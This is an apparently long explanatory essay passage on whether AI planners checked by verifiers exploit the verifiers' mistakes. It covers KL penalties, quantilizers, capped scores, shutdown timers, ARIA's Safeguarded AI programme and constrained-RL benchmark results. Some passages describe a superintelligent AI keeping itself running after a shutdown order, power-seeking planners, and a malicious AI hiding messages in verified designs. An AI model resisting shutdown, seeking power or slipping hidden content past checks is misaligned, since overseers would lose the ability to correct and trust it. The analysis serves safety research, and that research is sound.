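Dai's point applies to any generator used often enough. If a thousand grid operators each released one plan a day from the untrained planner, with no ranking, they would together release about 1.3 unsafe plans a day, even though each plan has only a 0.13% chance of being unsafe. That rate would be a nuisance if each unsafe plan blew a fuse, but unacceptable if each caused a disaster.

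### A verifier as filter and as training target

Whether Turner's objection applies to a guaranteed-safe system depends on what the generator pursues.

Turner's objection does not apply if developers build the generator without reference to the verifier and use the verifier only to filter the generator's plans. No part of that system searches for the verifier's mistakes. The generator's learned tendencies alone determine how often it proposes plans that the verifier wrongly accepts, and filtering does not change the odds of those plans relative to other accepted plans.

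On this view, the protection against false accepts comes from the generator's learned tendencies, and the filter adds none. Turner considered an AI without such tendencies, which picks at random from all plans above a threshold, and thought that its plans might still tend to involve building a dangerous AI. This could happen if harmful plans outnumber harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan has 100 steps with ten options at each. If a harmful way of passing fixes 20 steps and a harmless way fixes 30, the harmful plans have ten more free steps, so there are ten billion times as many of them. A learned generator avoids this only because it gives most of those harmful plans almost no probability.

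Turner rejects designs in which a generator pursues the verifier's approval. In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, he calls every approach that aims to align an agent to a robust grading scheme "doomed", because it gives the AI a reason to search for errors that raise its grade.

He had earlier estimated about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor-level intelligence, and about a 90% chance that the same holds for a grader somewhat smarter than the actor. These estimates are about trained graders, so they don't cover a hand-written proof checker, but a learned world model could have the same weakness.

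*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar distinction for "helper" systems that assist or check a main AI. A main system is more likely to exploit a helper that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little effect on its goal.

Turner argues that reward shapes a network's habits, and that the resulting agent need not care about reward or grades. A generator trained on the verifier's output might therefore learn habits that get its plans accepted without coming to want approval. That would answer his worry about motives, but some of those habits could still be exploits, since training reinforces a bad plan that the verifier accepts as much as a sound one.

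Turner also makes an exception for graders that a planner cannot exploit. If operators list a few plans they already know are good, and the verifier accepts only those, even an exact maximizer does no harm. He expects this protection to disappear when people use a grader to recognize good outcomes that they could not have brought about themselves. A guaranteed-safe system for open-ended work would use a grader this way, but a narrow system, such as the grid planner, might not.

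### Softened choice under uncertainty

In the same discussion, Jacob Cannell argued that useful AI will not rely on argmax anyway. A planner's uncertainty about the distant future compounds, partly because its calculations are approximate and partly because of physics. Its estimates of far-off outcomes are therefore noisy, and argmax over noisy estimates selects for the noise. He thought that handling uncertainty properly leads to something closer to softmax, which gives every option some chance:

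P(i) = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

Here vᵢ is the estimated value of option i, and T, the temperature, sets how widely choices spread across the options. *we can do better than argmax*, an essay on choosing what to work on, illustrates the difference with made-up numbers. Someone using argmax goes to the best restaurant every day, while someone using softmax might go there about 70% of the time, to the second best 20% of the time and to the third best 5%.

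Softmax weakens the optimizer's curse. In the earlier case of a thousand equally good options, softmax with a temperature of 1 cuts the average disappointment from 3.24 to 1.0, and adding more options barely changes the lower figure. But softmax sometimes picks a clearly worse option.

A commenter on the restaurant essay objected that it gives no principled reason for using softmax. In theory, the best policy is still an argmax if it counts what the planner could learn from trying each option. Softmax would then be a convenient approximation for planners that cannot do the full calculation, as most real planners probably cannot.

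Dai asked which of the usual arguments about AI risk would fail if softmax replaced argmax. His example was a superintelligent AI with a flawed utility function that receives an order to shut down. If the AI estimates that staying on has far higher utility, softmax gives that choice a probability close to 1, and the outcome is the same as with argmax.

The formula supports his claim. An option whose score is higher by one unit of temperature is only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as its rival, but a lead of ten units makes it about 22,000 times as likely. Softened choice therefore protects against small differences in score, many of which are noise, but does little against a plan whose score is far too high because of a large model error.

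Cannell also claimed that over long horizons, uncertainty makes small errors in the utility function unimportant, and planners converge on "empowerment", which means keeping their options open and gaining influence over what happens next. Dai remained unpersuaded. Even if Cannell is right, the specification would have to cover a planner's attempts to gain influence.

### Training with a KL penalty

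The softmax formula treats all options as equally likely beforehand. Training with a KL penalty leads to a similar formula that also takes the base distribution into account. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed the training objective:

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The base distribution is π₀, the trained one is π, r(x) is the score of output x, and β is the weight of the penalty. The average is over outputs drawn from π. The best possible π is

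π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can rearrange the objective into β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when the divergence from π\* is zero, which requires π to equal π\*.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the score as evidence. Training then approximates the updated distribution. An output that the base model would rarely produce stays rare unless its score is high enough to make up for it.

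Comparing two outputs shows where argmax comes back in:

π\*(x)/π\*(y) = [π₀(x)/π₀(y)] · exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

If x scores higher than y, the exponential grows without limit as β approaches 0, so it eventually outweighs any base odds in favour of y, as long as the base gives x some probability. In the limit, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring output, or to several outputs if they tie. When β is very large, the exponential stays near 1 and the planner's odds stay close to the base odds.

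The table applies this to the grid planner, with load as the score. The operator releases the first plan that passes the verifier.

| Penalty weight β | KL from base (nats) | Share of proposals that pass | Average released load | Unsafe share of released plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 99.997% | 0.60 | 0.13% |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.70 | 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 97.7% | 0.79 | 14% |
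| 0.025 | 8 | 50% | 0.92 | 68% |
| 0.0125 | 32 | 0.003% | 0.98 | 99% |

At the lowest weight shown, the planner still samples, but an operator could hardly tell its released plans from an exact maximizer's. Developers would get the same mix of released plans if they trained the planner to avoid refused plans by giving those plans an extremely low score, because the order of filtering and reweighting makes no difference.

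Without any penalty, the optimum is to produce only the top-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would hold even if the score were perfect and the training explored every output. As signs of this in practice, they cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code in which models trained for reward lost fluency and variety. Learned generators can therefore move far towards argmax, though the loss of variety does not show that any of them found the true maximum.

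The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen threshold. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, an explicit penalty raised the learned score at a given KL but not the true score. Early stopping also keeps a model near its base, but the exact Bayesian result probably does not apply to it. An operator who stops early can't calculate the unsafe share from the formula and would have to measure it.

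The formula also qualifies Turner's objection to training on a verifier's output. Suppose developers reward the generator with 1 for every accepted plan and 0 for every refused one, and keep the KL penalty. Accepted plans all score the same, so the optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and false accepts become no more common relative to sound plans. Without the penalty, every mix of accepted plans earns the same reward, including one made up entirely of false accepts, and which mix the generator settles on depends on the details of training.

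Even with the penalty, such training can hide a dangerous generator. When demand rose in the earlier example, only 2.3% of the planner's proposals passed, and 94% of those were unsafe. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training on the verdict alone would raise the pass rate to 99.8% if it reached its optimum. The unsafe share of released plans would still be 94%, but the operator would no longer have the low pass rate as a warning.

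## The view that designers can limit the pressure

Designers can use a KL penalty to control how hard a planner pushes towards high scores. They can also choose which plans earn the top score, how the planner picks among those plans and how long it may run. On this view, even a very capable planner can produce moderate plans if extreme ones score no higher. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the most detailed version of this view for guaranteed-safe systems.

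### Specifications that a plan can satisfy completely

In that paper, Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish safety specifications from reward functions, the scores that learning systems are trained to raise. A reward function may have no upper limit, as when a factory AI earns a point for every item it makes. The framework excludes specifications with no upper limit, because no plan could fully satisfy one and the pressure to score higher would never end.

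A ceiling helps only if designers set it at the right level. In the recommender example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a ceiling of 10 on the sum of revenue and engagement quality would have stopped the machine when utility was at its peak of 20. A ceiling of 14 would have let utility fall back to 16, where it started.

Suppose the grid operator needs a load of 0.75 to meet the day's demand and gives every load from 0.75 upwards the same top score. An exact maximizer then ranks 0.75 and 1.00 equally, and the specification doesn't determine how it chooses among the accepted loads that meet demand. If it picks each with equal probability, 40% of its plans lie in the gap. If it keeps the untrained planner's relative odds among those loads, only 2% do.

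### Capped success, the status quo and a timer

Dalrymple's 2023 *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* calls for a task limited enough that a search can find the highest-scoring plan, and for a scoring rule under which that plan is harmless. This approach does not rely on a weak planner.

The performance measure should have upper and lower limits or be binary, such as whether a catastrophe occurred. It should also cover the whole course of events, including the AI's actions, because scoring only the final state would reward the AI for reaching a good one by any means.

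A binary measure still gives a planner a reason to gain power, because more power can always make success a little more likely. Arbital's cauldron-filling agent built helpers for this reason. Dalrymple therefore caps the probability that counts towards the score, for example at 98%. Every plan at least 98% likely to succeed then scores the same, so using helpers to raise the probability further adds nothing to the score.

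A 2% failure rate may be tolerable for filling a cauldron, but not for avoiding catastrophe. A system that released one plan a week, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, would cause about one catastrophe a year. In forum comments under the name davidad, Dalrymple gave one catastrophic event per millennium as an example of a reasonable risk threshold. To meet that threshold at one plan a week, each plan would need a 99.998% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A cap that high would again reward a planner for gaining power to raise that chance from 99.9% to 99.998%, so a cap relieves much less of the pressure when the goal is safety than when it is an ordinary task.

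The cap also does not rule out plans that succeed by extreme means, such as flooding the building to fill the cauldron. The list therefore includes subtracting a penalty for divergence from the status quo, meaning how the world would develop if no powerful AI acted. If the grid's usual load is 0.60 and the task needs 0.75, the penalty favours 0.75, the smallest change that meets the requirement. The planner still goes to an edge, but that edge is the minimum load the task requires. If the model is slightly too optimistic there, the operator may fail to meet demand, which is usually better than overheating the line. The penalty cannot help if the task requires a load of 0.95.

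The penalty also creates an incentive for a planner to take control of things unrelated to its task, because it could reduce its measured divergence by making sure they went as predicted. To address this, Dalrymple proposes that the world model allow a wide range of human decisions without assigning probabilities to them. The system then scores a plan by its largest divergence across that range, and Dalrymple expects leaving people alone to be the best way to keep this score low.

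A commenter asked Dalrymple how he would define divergence. Any useful plan has many small effects that spread through the world, and the measure must allow these but rule out the AI propagandizing people. The list does not define divergence. In other comments, Dalrymple suggested comparing the results of the AI's plan with the cases in which the goal would have been met anyway. For the grid, these are the days when the load would have reached 0.75 without the AI. If the untrained planner's loads represent the status quo, a planner that matched those days exactly would be in the gap 2% of the time.

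The last limit is a shutdown timer, which Dalrymple prefers to a shutdown button. Kolly and Segerie's explanation of his plan, which he proofread, describes rewards that turn negative after a set time unless the agent has stopped safely. The time limit might be a week for the main policy and a minute for the narrow agents it trains. Gaining power is then less useful to the agent, because any benefit has to come before the deadline.

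A short deadline also makes each proof more reliable. With the earlier error rate of one in a thousand per step, the guarantee is about 99% for a ten-step plan and 90% for a hundred-step plan. But over ten consecutive ten-step plans, the guarantee falls back to 90% unless the operators correct the model between plans.

Kolly and Segerie hypothesize that training can produce agents that respect such deadlines. They also describe a later stage that brings back some selection pressure. Developers would train several policies, calculate each one's expected utility for every stakeholder, and use a bargaining program to choose among them. The optimizer's curse also applies to these estimates. With ten policies, the pressure from this choice is at most 1.4 nats, but it grows as developers add more.

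### Sampling broadly from correct plans

Another way to choose among acceptable plans is to sample widely from them. Dalrymple proposed this mainly to prevent hidden messages. A malicious AI could encode harmful information in irrelevant details of an engineering design and still prove that the design meets its specification.

If only one output satisfies the specification, the AI cannot encode anything in its choice of output. If the acceptable outputs differ only trivially, for example in the order of items in a list, software can convert them to a standard form. Most real problems, though, have many acceptable plans that differ in what they do, so designers can try to limit how many there are. An AI that chooses one of four such plans each day can send at most 2 bits a day, a rate davidad thought might be acceptable.

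When there are too many acceptable plans for this, he suggests generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. These neural networks build an object step by step and learn to produce each possible object with probability proportional to its score. If every accepted plan scores 1 and every refused plan scores 0, an ideal GFlowNet produces all accepted plans equally often, while an exact maximizer could produce the same one every time.

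Dalrymple hopes to derive an upper bound on the KL divergence between the AI's observable behaviour and the centre, or average, of all correct behaviours. Such a bound would limit hidden messages. If every distribution of plans the AI could adopt lies within 2 bits of the same reference, each output gives an observer at most 2 bits of information, on average, about which distribution the AI adopted. He also expects GFlowNet training to discourage needlessly complex plans and biased sampling among equally complex ones. He says he has not worked out all the details.

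The bound was not designed to prevent false accepts, and it protects against them much less well. "Correct" here can only mean that a plan satisfies the formal specification, so the average includes plans in the gap. If the average covers all grid loads from 0 to 1.00 evenly, 10% of it lies in the gap. A planner that matched the average perfectly would then be unsafe 10% of the time, compared with 0.13% for the untrained planner. A planner allowed to move 2 bits away from the average could choose plans in the gap about 80% of the time.

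The result also depends on how designers weight plans. In the earlier example with invented numbers, harmful 100-step plans outnumbered harmless ones by ten billion to one, so sampling them uniformly would nearly always produce a harmful plan. Giving simple plans more weight would help only if the harmless plans were simpler than the harmful ones.

### Heavy-tailed errors

KL limits can also fail when a few plans have enormously inflated scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors grow. Roughly, however small the KL limit and however high the target score, some policy within the limit reaches that score on average while being no more useful than the base model.

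Suppose a plan's score under the base distribution exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t of at least 1. The average score is then 2. Consider a policy that behaves like the base 99.995% of the time and otherwise samples from the base's plans that score above a million. Those plans average two million, so they raise the policy's average score by about 100. The policy's KL divergence from the base is at most 0.00005 × ln(10¹²), or 0.0014 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would take 5,000 nats.

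The high scores in this example come from errors, and the policy changes only one plan in 20,000. If the true value of plans varies within ordinary limits, the average true value stays almost the same, even though the operator sees scores about fifty times higher.

The formula that Korbak and colleagues derived for the best policy under a KL penalty also fails here. Its constant Z is infinite, and the training objective has no maximum, because a policy can always score higher on it by picking even rarer and more overrated plans.

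The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and his co-authors also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the KL penalty lets the best policies become as useful as desired. They measured the tails of existing learned reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed errors, but warned that future sources of reward might differ.

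A bounded score removes this danger, because a change of 0.0014 nats can move the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.03. Designers who rely on a KL limit therefore have good reason to cap the score as well.

Harm is harder to cap, because one accepted plan might trip a single power line while another might black out a country. If harm is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, then by the same mathematics a KL limit does not cap average harm, even when the score the planner optimizes is bounded.

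### Quantilizers

Designers can avoid this problem by limiting how much the planner can raise the probability of any single plan. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a planner of this kind in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the plans in a base distribution by score and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 0.01, it might draw a thousand plans and pick one at random from the best ten.

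If P is the base distribution and Q the quantilizer's distribution, no plan's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q. For any cost c(y) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(y) · c(y)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost, even if nobody can write the cost function down. If one base plan in a million is harmful and q is 0.01, at most one quantilized plan in 10,000 is harmful. Taylor also showed that no other method achieves a higher expected score while guaranteeing the same bound for every possible cost function.

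In the grid example, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of accepted loads delivers an average load of about 0.87, against 0.60 for a single draw from the untrained planner. About 13% of its plans are unsafe, the most the bound allows, because all the plans in the gap are among the top-scoring 1%. Best-of-100 has the same limit on how much more likely it can make a plan, and it does about as badly.

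The guarantee depends on how rare unsafe plans are in the base distribution. If training has already raised the grid planner's mean load to 0.80, 14% of its accepted plans are unsafe before any quantilizing, and the bound for q = 0.01 exceeds 100%. A very low base rate is also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a million is harmful, testers would need to check about three million random plans and find none harmful.

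Risk also accumulates with use. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, a thousand operators who each release a plan a day would together expect a harmful plan every ten days. The bound weakens much faster if the system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q = 0.01, three steps can make a particular sequence a million times as likely, so even a base risk of one in a million provides no guarantee. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but the generator then has to propose good complete plans.

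For very hard tasks, the guarantee may offer no protection. If only one base plan in a million works, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to find such plans reliably. Its bound then allows a million times the base risk.

### Aiming for a target level

Jobst Heitzig's *My lab's small AI safety agenda* starts from the belief that nobody can define human welfare precisely enough for a powerful AI to maximize it safely. He concludes that powerful AI should not maximize anything and proposes agents that aim for a target level instead. The user sets an acceptable interval for the expected return, the long-term total of rewards with later ones counting for less. The learning algorithm then looks for any policy whose expected return falls inside that interval.

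One objection is that such an agent would still maximize its probability of hitting the target. Heitzig answered that the user also sets the desired probability of success well below 100%, which resembles Dalrymple's cap. Another commenter argued that any consistent agent maximizes some function. Heitzig agreed that one can always construct a function that fits an agent's behaviour after the fact, for instance by giving 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. But he said this does not show that the agent chose its behaviour by searching for a maximum, and he worries about that search.

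A third commenter thought the main danger was a highly competent agent with the wrong goals, whether or not it maximizes them. In this commenter's view, an AI that turned 10% of the world into paperclips and filled the rest with other worthless things would be no better than a paperclip maximizer. Heitzig answered that people might survive an AI that converted only 10% of the world. He thinks giving up maximization is necessary for safety but not sufficient, and he also wants to stop any agent, human or artificial, from gaining too much power.

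Many policies hit the same target, which is again a difficulty for a verifier. A grid planner that sends a load of 0.45 on half of all days and 0.95 on the other half averages 0.70, and half its plans are unsafe. The planner trained with a KL penalty of 0.10 has the same average load, but only 2.1% of its released plans are unsafe. The user would have to restrict how the loads vary as well as their average.

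### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple developed his ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder in the UK. His original programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed training policies with safety guarantees that covered a limited period. A backup policy with stronger guarantees would take over whenever the main one failed verification. One example specification limited the probability that the AI would harm someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing, which is close to the status-quo comparison in his list. Dalrymple also wanted the trained controller to outperform uncertified ones, a goal that could put pressure on the verifier even if the safety specification was bounded.

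ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme in late 2025. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants for its main phase, because he now expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, which include power grids, according to its updated programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple became a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann replaced him as programme director. In January 2026, Dalrymple told the Guardian, as reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, that the science needed to make AI systems reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, and the next best thing was to control and mitigate the damage.

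Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, moves the £18 million once intended for machine learning into tools that help AI agents write machine-checked proofs. Cybersecurity is the first application, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. The thesis keeps the comparison with an AI that does nothing as an example of a specification, but it does not mention GFlowNets, KL bounds or capped scores. Dalrymple had hoped to fund an experiment by the end of 2025 on whether GFlowNet training reduces the risk of hidden messages, but the thesis does not report one.

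The programme now focuses on strengthening the checks. Dalrymple argued in the 2025 interview that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. He wants AI companies to train their models with the programme's open-source tools. That would make the verifier a training target, which Turner warned about.

ARIA is spending £22 million of the programme's £59 million on eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Applications for a further round opened in September 2026 and close on 31 October, and ARIA plans to notify applicants on 30 November. The eight projects could show how much proof-writing AI can take over, but their stated aim does not include testing whether caps or KL limits keep a planner away from a verifier's mistakes.

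## How close trained controllers come to their safety limits

Robotics researchers train simulated robots under numerical safety limits and publish how much of each limit the robots use. These figures are evidence in the disagreement about whether learned planners behave like maximizers. If trained systems seldom reach extremes, as Turner's account suggests, many robots should stop well short of their limits. An exact maximizer would finish at the limit whenever it binds.

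Most of the data come from constrained reinforcement learning. A robot learns by trial and error to earn reward while a separate signal counts unsafe events. Training is meant to keep the average count below a set limit.

### How training adjusts the price of a violation

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for safe learning. The aim is to find the policy π that solves

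maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r is the average total reward in an episode (one attempt at the task), J_c is the average total cost, and d is the limit the designer picks.

A fixed penalty for each unsafe event would be simpler, but designers can't calculate beforehand which penalty will give the safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing useful. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training instead. They look for the policy that maximizes, and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 that minimizes, the quantity

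J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier acts as the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c − d))

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. A positive price can hold steady only when the average cost equals the limit.

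Suppose a robot that accepts an average cost of c can earn a reward of 10√c, and the limit on c is 25. Training subtracts a penalty of λ for each unit of cost, so the robot does best where the extra reward from one more unit, 5/√c, equals λ. When λ is 0.5, the best cost is 100, which is over the limit, so training raises λ. When λ is 2, the best cost is only 6.25, so training lowers λ. It settles at λ = 1, with a cost of exactly 25 and a reward of 50.

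A less skilful robot might earn a reward of only 4√c at cost c. The penalty per unit of cost then settles at 0.4 and the reward at 20, but the cost is again 25. The update can therefore bring a weak policy to the limit as well as a strong one, as long as the policy can gain reward by incurring more cost. The cost stays below the limit only if the robot would not exceed the limit even without a penalty.

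*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses a cruder update, in which the multiplier rises by 0.01 after an episode that violates the constraint and falls by 0.01 after any other episode. These changes balance when half of all episodes violate the constraint, so the average cost can settle well above the limit if the violations are large.

### Measured costs

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tests in which a point robot, a wheeled car or a four-legged robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. In the experiments by Ray and colleagues, each episode had 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A robot could therefore be unsafe 2.5% of the time and still comply.

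Ray and colleagues measured how far each policy's cost exceeded the limit of 25, as a fraction of the excess for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that they trained without a limit. Over 18 environments, the excess was 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's for the Lagrangian version of PPO, 1.8% for the Lagrangian version of a related algorithm, TRPO, and 59% for constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update. If unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 125, for instance, an excess of 2.6% would mean a cost of 27.6.

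This measure records zero excess for every cost below 25, so it can't show how much margin a compliant policy kept. A policy can perform poorly and still be unsafe. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost none of the unconstrained policy's reward but still exceeded the cost limit in some runs.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares four methods on six tasks, all with a cost limit of 20, and reports costs both above and below that limit. The first three tasks require a simulated body to run or walk, and the others are goal, box-pushing and button tasks.

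| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PbCRL | RLSF | PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20.8 | 20.3 | 14.5 | 22.5 |
| Walker2d | 19.5 | 17.8 | 13.9 | 20.4 |
| Humanoid | 19.7 | 19.2 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| Goal | 20.7 | 18.5 | 8.2 | 27.0 |
| Push | 19.8 | 20.7 | 14.4 | 28.2 |
| Button | 18.5 | 19.1 | 3.4 | 25.7 |
| Average | 19.8 | 19.3 | 11.9 | 24.3 |

PPO-Lagrangian used 99% of its allowance on average, and PbCRL, the method the paper introduces, used 96%. RLSF stayed well inside the limit, and PPO-BT exceeded it on every task. All four methods trained under the same nominal limit, so the margin depended heavily on the method.

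Methods that stayed further below the limit often earned less reward. On the goal task, RLSF earned about a quarter of PPO-Lagrangian's reward. But exceeding the limit did not reliably increase reward, because PPO-BT earned less than PPO-Lagrangian on all three running and walking tasks. On the pushing and button tasks, the limit was so tight that every method's reward fell to near zero. PPO-Lagrangian still used 99% of its allowance on the pushing task and 93% on the button task.

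A larger comparison found the same separation between reward and closeness to the limit. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with an average cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 23 of the 24 cases but had the highest reward among compliant policies in only two. P3O, which gradually raises its penalty after violations, had the highest reward among compliant policies in eight cases but broke the limit in seven others. PPO trained without a limit complied in three cases, presumably because those tasks gave it little reason to incur costs.

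Tomilin and colleagues also varied the training settings. For PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods, costs stayed close to the limit under most settings, while rewards varied widely. On one box-pushing task, changing only the setting that restricts how far each update can move the policy raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from at most 34 to about 81. The earlier policy was therefore far from the best reward available, so a controller can be close to its cost limit without being close to maximizing reward.

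This weakens the case for expecting imperfect optimization to leave a margin. These policies fell short of the best reward, which is consistent with Turner's claim that learned planners rarely maximize. But a planner can press against a limit for reasons that have little to do with how well it searches.

### Allowances that bring little reward

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) tested ten existing methods with cost limits of zero and 15. On easier tasks, such as keeping a moving robot under a speed limit, raising the cost limit made the policies correspondingly less safe but hardly improved their rewards. On harder tasks, it raised rewards modestly and made safety clearly worse.

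The multiplier helps explain why policies use their allowance of unsafe steps even though it gains them so little reward. When violations are below the limit, the penalty for them falls, possibly to zero, and training no longer pushes the policy to remove the remaining unsafe steps. An exact maximizer would take unsafe steps only where they increased reward, but a learned policy may take them because it wasn't trained to be more careful.

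Setting the limit to zero removes this permission, but then the multiplier can never fall, because costs can't be negative and the average cost therefore can't drop below the limit. This makes training depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value. A low value may let the robot keep behaving unsafely, and a high one may make it too cautious to do its task.

Many policies still far exceeded the cost limit of zero. When a point robot had to reach goals among dense hazards, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 42, and only 47% of its episodes were free of violations. CUP had an average cost of 110, with 15% of episodes free of violations. CPO had an average cost of 9.3, with 86% of episodes free of violations, but its average reward was negative.

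Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining danger to noisy training and to cost signals too rare to teach the policy much. In these cases the policy exceeds its safety limit because it failed to find safe behaviour, and it would do so even if it had no tendency to push toward the limit. An operator who saw only the final costs could mistake these overshoots for the result of strong optimization.

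### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A safety filter, or shield, checks each action just before the robot takes it and replaces any that could lead to a violation. A filter is more like a plan verifier than a limit on average cost is, because every action has to pass.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses a filter that predicts a simulated drone's motion over the next 20 control steps, with a model of the motion and a bound on the model's error. The filter accepts an action if, for every error within the bound, the drone can stay inside its limits and reach a region where a backup controller can keep it safe. Otherwise, the filter changes the action as little as needed to make this possible.

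The smallest change that makes a rejected action acceptable to the filter always moves it to the edge of the accepted set. Repair can therefore create a boundary solution even if the policy never searched for one. For example, a grid verifier that repaired a load of 1.20 this way, instead of refusing it, would release a load of 1.00, which lies in the gap.

The drone had to fly a figure of eight, but its permitted area was 5% smaller than the full figure, so perfect tracking would have broken the limits. Without a filter or a penalty, the drone violated a limit in 82.8% of training steps. Penalizing each violation reduced this to 67.0% at best. With the filter, the rate was about 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so the filter could always find a solution.

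When the researchers removed the filter after training, every policy violated the limits. How well each policy flew without the filter depended on the penalty it had received for corrections during training, which was proportional to the squared size of each correction. The table shows the average score for tracking the figure of eight, out of a maximum of 250.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
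|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a light penalty, the policy came to depend on the filter and could barely track the path without it, but at a penalty of 10 or more, its average score was the same with or without the filter. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 lowered the drone's score by about 5% with the filter on.

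Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how abruptly the motor commands changed, which is only an indirect sign of how often the filter intervened. Abrupt changes can occur when a controller repeatedly issues commands that would cross a limit and the filter overrides them. The measure fell from 16.4 for the policy trained without a filter or penalty to 7.5 with the filter and a correction penalty of 1, and to 3.0 with a penalty of 100. This drop is consistent with fewer or smaller corrections, though a smoother flying style could also contribute.

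The trade-off between penalties and performance also appeared in an earlier experiment on a simulated running robot, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021). Larger penalties for triggering an intervention made the trained robot safer but lowered its reward.

These results suggest that when a plan verifier repairs plans during training, it can remove the generator's incentive to stay within the limits by itself. Penalizing repairs restores that incentive, but only for plans the verifier catches, because an unsafe plan that it wrongly accepts is neither repaired nor penalized.

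The drone's filter could also produce false accepts, because its guarantee covered only errors within the assumed bound. In simulation, the researchers set the bound at the largest error they saw when the drone took random actions from random starting states. A trained policy does not act randomly and may take the drone more often into states where the model is less accurate. For the real drone, the largest measured error was 0.127, but the data included many outliers, so the researchers used a bound of 0.052 (the average error plus three standard deviations). The guarantee therefore did not cover some errors they had already measured.

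### Planners and policies in a learned world model

The benchmarks with cost limits count violations in the simulator, so a policy can't lower its measured cost by exploiting a wrong prediction. But a robot that relies on a learned world model can choose an unsafe action because the model wrongly predicts it is safe.

In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three main ways of using a world model. An explicit planner uses the model to compare possible action sequences each time it has to act. A policy can instead learn from experience the model generates. It may then act without consulting the model, but it can still retain the model's biases. Developers can also use a model only to test or rank behaviour, without letting it issue actions directly. Wang and colleagues warn that optimization can favour actions whose results the model predicts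 too optimistically.

Planners and policies can differ in which errors they exploit. A planner searches afresh in every situation, so it can exploit an error that occurs only there. A policy applies the same learned behavior across many situations, so errors that vary from one situation to another partly cancel.

Suppose a model estimates the values of 100 equally good actions with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 1. A planner that picks the action with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 2.5 on average. A policy that has to use the same action in 25 situations with independent errors averages 25 errors for each action, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 and the overestimate to 0.5. But if the model makes the same errors in all 25 situations, averaging doesn't reduce them, and the policy's overestimate is also 2.5.

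Learned policies may therefore protect against scattered noise in a model but remain vulnerable to systematic mistakes. A world model that omits a physical mechanism is likely to make similar mistakes wherever that mechanism matters, so switching from a planner to a policy would give little protection.

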